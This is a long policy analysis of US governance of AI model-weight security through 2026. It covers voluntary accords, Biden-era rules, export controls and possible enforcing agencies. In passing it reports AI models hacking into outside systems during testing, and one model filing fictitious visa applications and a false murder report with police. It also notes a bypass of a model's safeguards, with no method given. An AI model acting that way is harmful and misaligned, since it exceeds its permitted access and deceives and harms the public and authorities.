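President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the latest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. They did so after three of the companies disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during testing, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signers agreed on four layers of protection: internal controls, a team inside the company to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

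In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official criticizes the pact's wording. The official used to negotiate binding agreements for CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place, and nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. A government lawyer would insist on "will" or "shall". The signers used "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

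This reading is slightly too harsh. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces a later passage in which the signers describe each company as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That is firmer than a belief, but it still lets each company choose its own controls.

None of the four layers of the 2026 accord mentions the theft of weights. The first requires companies to monitor their models' abilities and behavior in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. These measures address harm caused by the models, whereas weight security is mostly about protecting the models from outsiders. The companies promised less on weight security in 2026 than in 2023, when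 they at least agreed to restrict access to the weights.

A company could count weight storage among its internal controls, and its auditor would then examine that storage. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers set up no common auditor and no single method of testing. One auditor could approve a company that protects its weights at SL2 and another could approve a company at SL4, and both would be right that the controls worked as intended. The signers could fix this by agreeing on shared levels at their regular meetings.

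People close to the Accord disagree about whether more should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the Accord as Washington formally adopting self-regulation as its answer to a run of safety failures. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", and the signers left room for a later law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the agreement as "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

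The unpublished framework for government review under Executive Order 14409 may come closer to protecting weights. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments, where access would be logged in detail and only certain employees could use them. If so, companies that take part accept some security conditions for their weights, but only during the review, and no reported term assigns a security level.

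### What voluntary commitments do well and badly

Voluntary commitments take effect quickly. The companies' 2023 commitments applied immediately, and within two years Google DeepMind had matched security levels to dangerous capabilities. By contrast, a Pentagon purchasing rule under Section 1513 might not arrive until late 2029.

Companies also know their own systems best, and they can change a policy as soon as it stops making sense. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels because it found the lists too rigid. A regulator that wrote RAND's 2024 measures into a rule could find them too rigid as well, and would need much longer to change them.

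Public promises may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could in principle pursue one that advertised strong protection for its weights and didn't provide it. But the promise would have to be specific, and it would be hard to show that a company had failed to provide "an appropriately secure environment". A California law goes further and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

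A company that is free to revise its policy can also weaken it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It records the changes openly, and some of them added oversight. But the company also narrowed its security standard in 2025 to exclude certain insiders and dropped its promise to pause in 2026, and nobody outside had the power to block either change. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Whether or not that recollection is accurate, government officials who had counted on the pause in 2025 would have had no way to insist on it a year later.

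Separate promises also do not establish a common security level. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to SL4, but neither has promised to reach it unilaterally. Below that, Google DeepMind uses SL2+ and Anthropic uses ASL-3, which are defined differently. Comparing them requires working out which attackers each company has in mind and which insiders it excludes. A shared set of levels would make the comparison easy even if compliance were voluntary.

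### Whether the promises caused the gap

Reliance on voluntary commitments fits the timing, since companies made them under both Biden and Trump, but the commitments can't have been much of an obstacle to new requirements. Three months after announcing the first commitments, the Biden administration imposed a new duty on companies, using an executive order to set a reporting threshold for large training runs.

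Voluntary commitments also do little to explain why the government has published no levels as guidance. A promise to protect weights is more useful when it refers to a scale, and the White House could have asked the companies, without any new law, to name the RAND level they meant to reach. That was hardly possible in July 2023, before RAND had published its final levels. By September 2026 those levels were two years old, and at least two of the companies that signed the Accord already referred to them in their own policies. The signers could have added a sentence about the levels to the Accord, and self-regulation alone can't explain why it has none.

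Section 1513 is further evidence against the view that voluntary commitments took the place of federal requirements. When Congress ordered a security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers in December 2025, leading developers had been publishing safety policies for two years. Lawmakers evidently didn't think those policies were enough when the government was the customer.

The explanation works better for the Trump administration, which has openly favored self-policing. Sacks's response to the Accord suggests that some officials now consider the matter settled, which could make a rule less likely while they hold office. But Mascellino notes that Trump had pushed back on calls for new safety rules before the companies signed anything. The Accord then gave the administration something to offer in place of rules.

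## Deregulation after January 2025 and the partial turn of 2026

President Trump began withdrawing federal AI policies on the day he returned to office, and his administration may have no security levels for model weights because it doesn't want to regulate AI developers. Deregulation could prevent such levels by removing measures that officials might have built them on and by discouraging agencies from proposing anything similar. How much deregulation explains their absence depends on whether the Biden administration had any levels to withdraw and whether the Trump administration has avoided regulation since.

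### What the Biden administration left behind

Four measures from the Biden years dealt with the weights of privately developed models. None of them graded the protection.

| Measure | What it did about weights | Levels of protection | Role of attackers | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Made developers report how they protected weights | None | Mentioned sophisticated threats without sorting them | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
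| BIS reporting rule, proposed September 2024 | Would have made the reports quarterly | None | None defined | Never became final |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Required a license to export the most advanced closed weights, and set security conditions for storage abroad | None, but three tiers of countries | Ranked countries by trust | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026 |
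| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Called for security standards at AI data centers on federal land | None; left the standards to agencies | None defined | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and computer security protected them. It also had to report its training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The reporting requirement described attackers only as sophisticated threats to the training process, a phrase that could cover both a criminal syndicate and a foreign intelligence service.

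Companies began reporting in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. The hypothetical company from the first section, which used 3 × 10^26 operations, would have had to report. But the order only required companies to describe their security and set no minimum standard, so the company could have reported that it kept its weights on an unencrypted laptop and continued to do so.

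In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed making this reporting quarterly. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report large projects planned for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds as more than 10^26 operations for a model and at least 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster. At full speed, a cluster that size could finish the hypothetical company's training run in about five weeks. According to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024), the reports would have described each company's cybersecurity measures in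 detail. BIS could therefore have compared companies' protection, but the proposal set no minimum and gave no scale for rating it.

The AI diffusion rule, which BIS published five days before Biden left office, required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) abroad. The threshold was again 10^26 operations. BIS exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a foreign government gains little from a model when it can download a better one.

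The rule's three tiers ranked countries rather than levels of security. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the tiers determined how easily a company could export advanced chips and certain weights, from close allies at the top to countries such as China at the bottom, for which BIS would refuse licenses by default. Two developers in California would have faced the same export rules even if one guarded its weights at SL4 and the other at SL1.

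Export licensing also does little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licenses. The rule's conditions for storing weights and advanced chips abroad came closer to weight security, and they relied partly on existing federal standards such as FedRAMP High. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule but a year for three paragraphs of the conditions on trusted data-center operators, presumably because secure facilities take time to build. The conditions again set a single pass-or-fail standard, and they applied to copies sent overseas but not to the original weights stored in the United States.

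Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for very large AI data centers. Only companies that built on that land would have had to follow the order's security standards, which were to cover model weights. The order left agencies to identify or write those standards. Of the four measures, this one probably offered the best opening for something like RAND's levels, because agencies would have had to decide how secure a data center holding frontier weights should be.

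RAND published its final security levels in 2024, before three of these four measures appeared. Biden's officials therefore had some chance to use RAND's levels, but they set no levels of any kind. This suggests that deregulation is not the whole explanation. The evidence is perhaps fairly weak, because the reporting proposal carried out instructions from 2023, the diffusion rule was mostly about chips, and Executive Order 14141 postponed the question in the administration's last week.

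### How the measures ended, and the reasons officials gave

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's actions on many subjects, so the revocation alone shows little about his objections to this one. He gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which treated existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and made it US policy to sustain the country's dominance in AI. It required officials to review all actions taken under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. BIS never finalized its reporting proposal, which was meant to carry out Biden's order.

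On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended the many countries placed in the second tier. These objections concern paperwork, chips and diplomacy. The department dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule, so nobody had to argue that weights were safe enough without it.

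For the next 18 months, the diffusion rule remained law but went unenforced, because Commerce had told its enforcement staff to ignore it without going through the procedure for repealing it. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule "remains legally in effect", and that the press release ending its enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Until late 2026, Commerce could therefore in principle have revived a federal control on model weights by changing an instruction to its own staff.

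BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule and deleted the control on weights in a new rule effective November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so an administration that wants the control back will have to write it again.

The rest of the new rule is hard to explain as deregulation. It requires a license worldwide for advanced chips going to data centers that rent out enough computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it adds license requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS may be stretching its legal authority, because the agency used to hold that renting out computing power was not an export. Officials who simply disliked regulation probably would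 not have imposed such strict chip controls on the AI industry in the same document that dropped the one federal control on weights.

One possible reason for that choice is that a thief still needs computing power to run a stolen model, so keeping chips away from China also makes stolen weights slightly less useful there. The effect is small because running a model takes little computing power, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted a stolen model for a few hundred hackers would need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains the rule differently, as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions, and doesn't mention weights.

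Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23, 2025, about six months after Biden signed it. He did so in Executive Order 14318, which speeds up federal permits for large data centers. The new order kept the idea of using federal land but did not replace the security standards that Biden's order had asked for.

### Theft and secure data centers in the AI Action Plan

On the same day, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Executive Order 14179 had called for. Much of the plan is deregulatory, including a recommendation that agencies find and remove rules that hold AI back. It also treats theft as a serious problem in two passages that bear on model weights.

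One passage recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI (the Commerce Department center that tests AI models) and the intelligence agencies work with leading AI companies to help them protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The passage offers help but sets no standard, so a company could receive a briefing on Chinese hacking groups without learning whether the government considered its security adequate.

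The other, more surprising passage recommends that data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies be able to withstand attacks by the most determined and capable states. This target is defined by the attacker's capability and is very close to RAND's SL5. To reach it, the plan recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

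Six months into a deregulatory administration, the White House had endorsed the central idea of RAND's scheme for the government's own use, but without the grading. The plan describes only the top of the scale, and it doesn't extend that standard to the commercial data centers where developers train their models and keep the originals. A model that the Pentagon ran in a building designed to stop a foreign intelligence service might therefore have an identical copy in an ordinary building, which would be the more sensible target for spies.

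The plan also makes it harder to blame deregulation for the lack of voluntary levels, because the administration used it to ask for standards. If NIST could help write a standard for the highest level, it could also have written easier, voluntary ones for developers facing less capable attackers.

### Control over releases in 2026

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was extremely good at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for new models, 15 months after it had set out to free AI from government.

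Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, he told reporters that he disliked parts of it and worried about losing ground to China. Technology companies had lobbied against some provisions, and David Sacks had reportedly raised objections with him in person. Officials had discussed requiring government approval of new models, but the order Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, made cooperation voluntary.

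That is good evidence for the deregulation explanation, because officials considered a binding requirement and it was dropped after the president and his allies objected that it would slow the industry. But the dispute was about the government's role in testing and approving models. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone proposed security levels for weights and was turned down.

Ten days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls of its kind. When the department lifted the controls at the end of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that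 froze its most advanced models*). But the administration's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory license. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the month's policymaking as a rapid series of changes in direction.

A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) links the order against Anthropic to wider worry in Washington that foreign adversaries would steal weights and that companies were not guarding against insiders. Earlier that month, Senator Jim Banks had written to the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the defense secretary to ask how the government could protect weights from China and others. He later co-sponsored S. 5601, the bill on reporting by Pentagon suppliers.

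Although the government was worried about theft, neither the order nor the reported terms for lifting it dealt with how Anthropic stored its weights.

Part of the answer may be that a trick for getting around a model's safeguards can be demonstrated. Officials can see what the model does and order the company to switch it off the same day. Weak storage has no visible effect until the weights are stolen, and possibly not even then, because a skilled thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An order to improve storage also has to specify how much improvement is enough, which requires having a standard ready. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits what the department did and doesn't depend on the department being opposed to regulation.

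### The demand for incident reports in October 2026

In October the administration began telling AI companies what they had to report, through the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump had set up that month under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Anthropic had disclosed that during testing one of its models submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department and sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The task force responded that every AI company had a national security duty to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone affected.

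*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning to all AI companies that delay, poor corrective action and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

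This demand has much less legal substance than a regulation, though it resembles one and, like the Biden order that Trump revoked, makes developers report to the government. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish account of Axios' reporting, notes that the task force specified no penalties. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. A company that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration, which is a real risk after June, but it's hard to name a law the company would have broken.

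Under the October demand, a developer also has something to report to the government only after it notices a breach, whereas Biden's order required developers to describe how they guarded their weights before anything went wrong. The theft of weights would presumably count as a breach, but a company without logs or monitoring might never discover that someone had copied them. The developers with the worst security could therefore have the least to report. A minimum security level would correct this, because RAND's higher levels require a company to watch for intruders.

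The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Weight security could fall under the first or last topic.

On October 13, the Justice Department took a different approach to theft by setting up its own AI task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum proposes to safeguard American leadership in AI "against compromise" by coordinating investigations and prosecutions, and by advising on laws that avoid burdensome regulation. The government would prosecute people who misuse or steal AI and let companies decide how to secure it. The threat of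 prosecution might deter an employee in California from selling a copy, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never plans to visit the United States.

### How much deregulation explains

The strongest argument for this explanation is timing. RAND's levels probably came out too late in Biden's term for his administration to base a rule on them, so the natural time to adopt them was 2025 and 2026, when the administration was hostile to AI regulation.

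Trump's own statements support it. In mid-September 2026, while several AI executives were asking for a slower pace, he rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. When he signed the White House Accord two weeks later, he promised never to stifle the industry. An official who wanted to propose mandatory security levels that month would have known that the president was likely to object. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described his approach in November as "outwardly hands-off".

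"Outwardly" is the right qualification, because by then his administration had forced one developer to take two models offline and told every developer to report incidents. A week later it extended chip controls to data centers around the world. He had also signed a huge defense bill whose Section 1513 orders a security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. His signature is weak evidence of his views, since presidents are very reluctant to veto such a bill. The other actions are stronger evidence, because the executive branch chose to take them.

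In each of these actions, officials saw an immediate threat to national security and had an existing power they could use quickly. The administration's deregulation seems to mean reluctance to write general rules for AI companies in advance, and it has still issued very forceful orders to particular companies. Graded security levels are a very clear example of such general rules, so deregulation still partly explains their absence even after the policy turn of 2026. But the explanation has to be narrower than "the Trump administration doesn't regulate AI".

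Even the narrow version covers only binding levels. Voluntary levels would have restricted nobody and would have given the Super Intelligence Force a ready-made way to ask a company how well it protects its weights.

### If the Biden measures had survived

If Trump had left all four measures in place, the hypothetical company would now be sending BIS quarterly reports that included a description of how it protects its weights. It would need a license or an exemption to put a copy in a data center abroad, and that data center might have to meet federal security conditions. If the company leased federal land for a new data center, it would have to follow the security standards the agencies had set. There would still be no minimum standard for the original weights on its own premises in the United States.

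Some of this follows directly from the texts, since the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was already in force and the diffusion rule had fixed compliance dates. The quarterly schedule is an inference, because it would have depended on BIS finishing its rule without large changes and on the rule surviving a court challenge. The standards for federal land are even more speculative, since agencies had not yet settled them.

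It is hardest to judge whether graded levels would have followed. If the reporting rule had become final in the spring of 2025, BIS would have collected about six rounds of reports by the autumn of 2026. Officials reading them would soon have seen that one company kept its weights in an isolated room while another let its whole development team copy them, and would have needed a way to describe the difference. RAND's scale was available, and at least one developer was already using it. BIS might well have published levels, first as guidance for filling in the form and later perhaps as a requirement. But it might also have filed the reports and done nothing. Biden's Commerce Department received reports under the order for about a year without producing levels from them.

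## Which agency could set and enforce levels

Biden's Commerce Department collected reports on how developers guarded their weights, but it probably could not have ordered any of them to do better. The US may therefore lack graded levels because agencies lack the legal authority to impose them, or the staff and money to use that authority. One way to find out is to consider how much of a simple rule each agency could carry out. Suppose the rule required every developer of a model above a set capability to meet SL3 within a year. Someone would have to define the capability, turn RAND's description of SL3 into requirements an inspector can check, make developers comply, and find out whether they have.

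### What a security regime needs

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how regulators and industry bodies handle these tasks elsewhere. It refers to seven American security regimes but lists eight: those for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, patient records, payment cards, government cloud services, classified information and sensitive defense information. The team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, using RAND's security levels as a reference point.

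The interviews took place between January and March 2025, as the new administration took office, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part. Few of the 17 interviewees worked at AI companies at the time. The team also found too little public data to tell which regimes produced the best security, so the study is more useful for understanding how such regimes work than for judging how effective they are.

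It concludes that a regime needs four elements: a leading body with legal authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. When any of these is weak, more companies fall short of the requirements. The industry group that set reliability standards for the power grid had plenty of expertise, but some utilities ignored it until 2005, when Congress gave it the power to penalize them. The health department had that power over patient records, but its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose.

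### How far each agency could get

No agency has all four elements for AI developers in general. The table gives the main legal basis for each agency's power and shows where the SL3 rule would fail.

| Body | Main legal basis | Whom it can bind | Where the SL3 rule would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | NIST's founding act; CAISI has no statute of its own | Federal agencies, through NIST's standards for their systems | A developer declines to follow it |
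| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who exports controlled technology or shares it with foreign nationals | A developer keeps its weights in the country and away from foreign nationals |
| CISA | Homeland Security Act of 2002, as amended | Civilian federal agencies | CISA orders a private company to change its security |
| Department of Defense | Purchasing law and Section 1513 | Its contractors | A developer has no defense contract |
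| NSA | Presidential directives and federal information security law | Operators of national security systems | The weights sit on an ordinary company server |
| Department of Energy | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Holders of nuclear weapons information, and its own contractors and tenants | The model's danger has nothing to do with nuclear weapons |
| Federal Trade Commission | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Most companies | The commission has to prove that weak storage is unfair to consumers |

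NIST could draft the levels. Its statute directs it to develop standards and guidelines, and a 2014 law specifically directs it to support voluntary cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure. It could publish a version of SL3 without further action by Congress, but it could not require private developers to follow that version. CAISI, the center within NIST that tests models, also depends on developers' cooperation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes CAISI's agreements to evaluate models before release as voluntary. A House bill, H.R. 8516, whose text appears on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, would establish CAISI by statute. That would make the center harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to give it regulatory power separately.

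The NSA could probably supply the capability threshold, since its director already decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. But that test covers only hacking ability, and the NSA can issue binding security instructions only for national security systems. Together, the NSA and NIST could define the whole rule, but they couldn't apply it to the hypothetical company from the first section, which has no government contracts. The Pentagon could require SL3 by contract, but only for companies that want its contracts.

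The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do the most to set and enforce security levels. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so BIS could require a license before any of them worked with the weights of a very capable model, and grant it only to companies that met Security Level 3 (SL3). BIS already rewards good security in a smaller way. Since 2016, it has generally not treated sending technical data abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects the data.

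But the export statute gives BIS power over transfers to foreign countries and people, and storing weights in the United States is not a transfer. The hypothetical company could give access only to US citizens and permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rules don't cover, and keep the weights on an unencrypted laptop. It would comply with the license requirement, but a criminal syndicate could still easily steal the weights. BIS would also have to write a new control first, because it deleted its only one on weights in November 2026.

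The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has little power over private companies. Its binding operational directives, including the new ones the White House ordered within 30 days in Executive Order 14409, apply only to civilian federal systems. It offers companies advice, testing and warnings. A 2022 law lets it require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, which helps it learn about breaches but not prevent them. CISA once had much stronger power over chemical plants, where it could require security in proportion to risk. Congress let that authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce those standards (Mitch et al.).

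The Atomic Energy Act gives the Department of Energy unusual power over information. It restricts nuclear weapons designs wherever they are, even if a private person worked them out without government help. If a model could reliably produce such designs, the department might argue that the weights contained restricted information. That claim would be novel, and it would not cover models whose main danger is hacking. Leases would be a simpler tool. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers, and it could require the tenants to meet SL3, but that would not bind developers elsewhere.

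The Federal Trade Commission has the broadest reach, because Section 5 of its founding act bans unfair or deceptive practices by nearly every kind of business. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the commission's use of this power against Wyndham, a hotel company whose weak security had exposed guests' payment cards. To call a practice unfair, the commission must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The theft of guests' card numbers fits this test easily. The test is harder to meet when a thief takes model weights, because the first victim is the developer. The public is harmed later, perhaps when the thief uses the model to break into a hospital, and the commission would have to connect that injury to how the developer stored the weights.

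A general rule would be harder still, because the commission would have to show that the unfair practice was widespread and go through a slow procedure with opportunities for hearings. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" data security because the order was too vague to enforce. Published levels would help with that problem, since an order could require specific measures, such as encrypting the weights and stopping direct access to them. Voluntary levels from NIST would also help with deception cases, because a public claim to meet SL3 is specific enough to test.

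### How a cybersecurity rule for water utilities failed

An agency could try to avoid these limits by reading an old law broadly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did so in March 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity at public water systems. No statute clearly required such checks, but under the Safe Drinking Water Act and its regulations, states inspect each system's equipment and operation every few years in what is called a sanitary survey. The EPA reasoned that pumps and treatment plants now run on computers, so inspecting their operation must include checking the computers' security. It announced this reading in a memorandum, without publishing a draft for comment.

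Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the following month, and two water-industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty and called it an interpretation. In 2018 Congress had required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including risks to their computers, and the challengers took this as evidence that Congress had not meant state inspectors to do the job. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided the case. About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran got into control equipment at a water authority in Pennsylvania.

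The EPA started from a stronger position than any agency would have with model weights. It already regulated water utilities, inspectors already visited them, and "equipment" was arguably broad enough to include a computer. An agency that wanted to impose SL3 on AI developers would have no existing inspections to build on and would probably face better-funded opponents than a group of water utilities. The case was partly about procedure, though, and the EPA might have done better if it had published a draft and taken comments, but it still would have needed a court to accept its reading of the law.

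Courts have since become less likely to accept such readings. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, and they must respect a statute that clearly gives a decision to the agency.

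Suppose the FTC tried to impose the SL3 rule by declaring that storing a dangerous model at SL1 is unfair to consumers. It would now have to show a court that "unfair" does include this, whereas under Chevron it only had to show that the word could reasonably be read that way. The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for rules of great economic and political significance, and a security mandate for the whole frontier AI industry might well be such a rule. After the water case, government lawyers have good reason to advise against trying.

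BIS is less exposed to legal challenge than other agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the usual public comment requirement and from ordinary court review, the kind at issue in *Loper Bright*. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but those claims are harder to win. These exemptions make export law attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly, even when the problem has little to do with exports.

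### Export controls on one company

The commerce secretary issued the order against Anthropic in a letter to its chief executive on June 12, 2026. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its account appears in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The secretary wrote that the company needed an individual license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date for the requirement. He gave no reason, though he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS enforces under the export statute.

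The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Gold reported for CNN that Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and similar ones worked on other public models. Its staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. The department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again in the last full week of June and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

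The department shut down two commercial products without new legislation, a published rule or a public explanation. The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but its practical effect was wider because Anthropic had to stop serving everyone. No court appears to have ruled on whether export law reaches that far, since Anthropic complied and negotiated.

The government could use the same method to impose SL3. Only about a dozen companies develop frontier models, so BIS could write to each of them, require a license for all foreign access, and offer to lift the requirement for any company that reached SL3. BIS took a similar first step in August 2022, when it sent the chip company Nvidia a letter requiring a license to sell its best AI chips to China. It turned that restriction into a general rule about six weeks later.

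A security regime built on letters could be set up quickly but would be fragile. Each letter would have to qualify as an export control, and a company that found its terms too expensive might sue. The administration could also treat a company it disliked more harshly than its competitors, and the competitors might never learn what standard it had applied. The regime would be much weaker on verification, RAND's third element, than on enforcement, its fourth. BIS can threaten severe penalties, but export enforcement officers aren't trained to judge whether an interface stops an engineer from copying a terabyte of weights.

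Some people who want tighter control evidently don't regard the June letter as a sufficient precedent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for explicit government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the group considers existing powers inadequate.

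### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's new task force might be a natural choice to set and enforce security levels. He announced it on October 4, 2026, in a social media post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will also consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies.

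Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force no stated powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes. A president can't create regulatory authority by setting up a committee, so the Force has only the authority its members bring from their own agencies. Its charter seems to reflect this limit, since it calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton has also said the Force will examine current law and possible steps for Congress.

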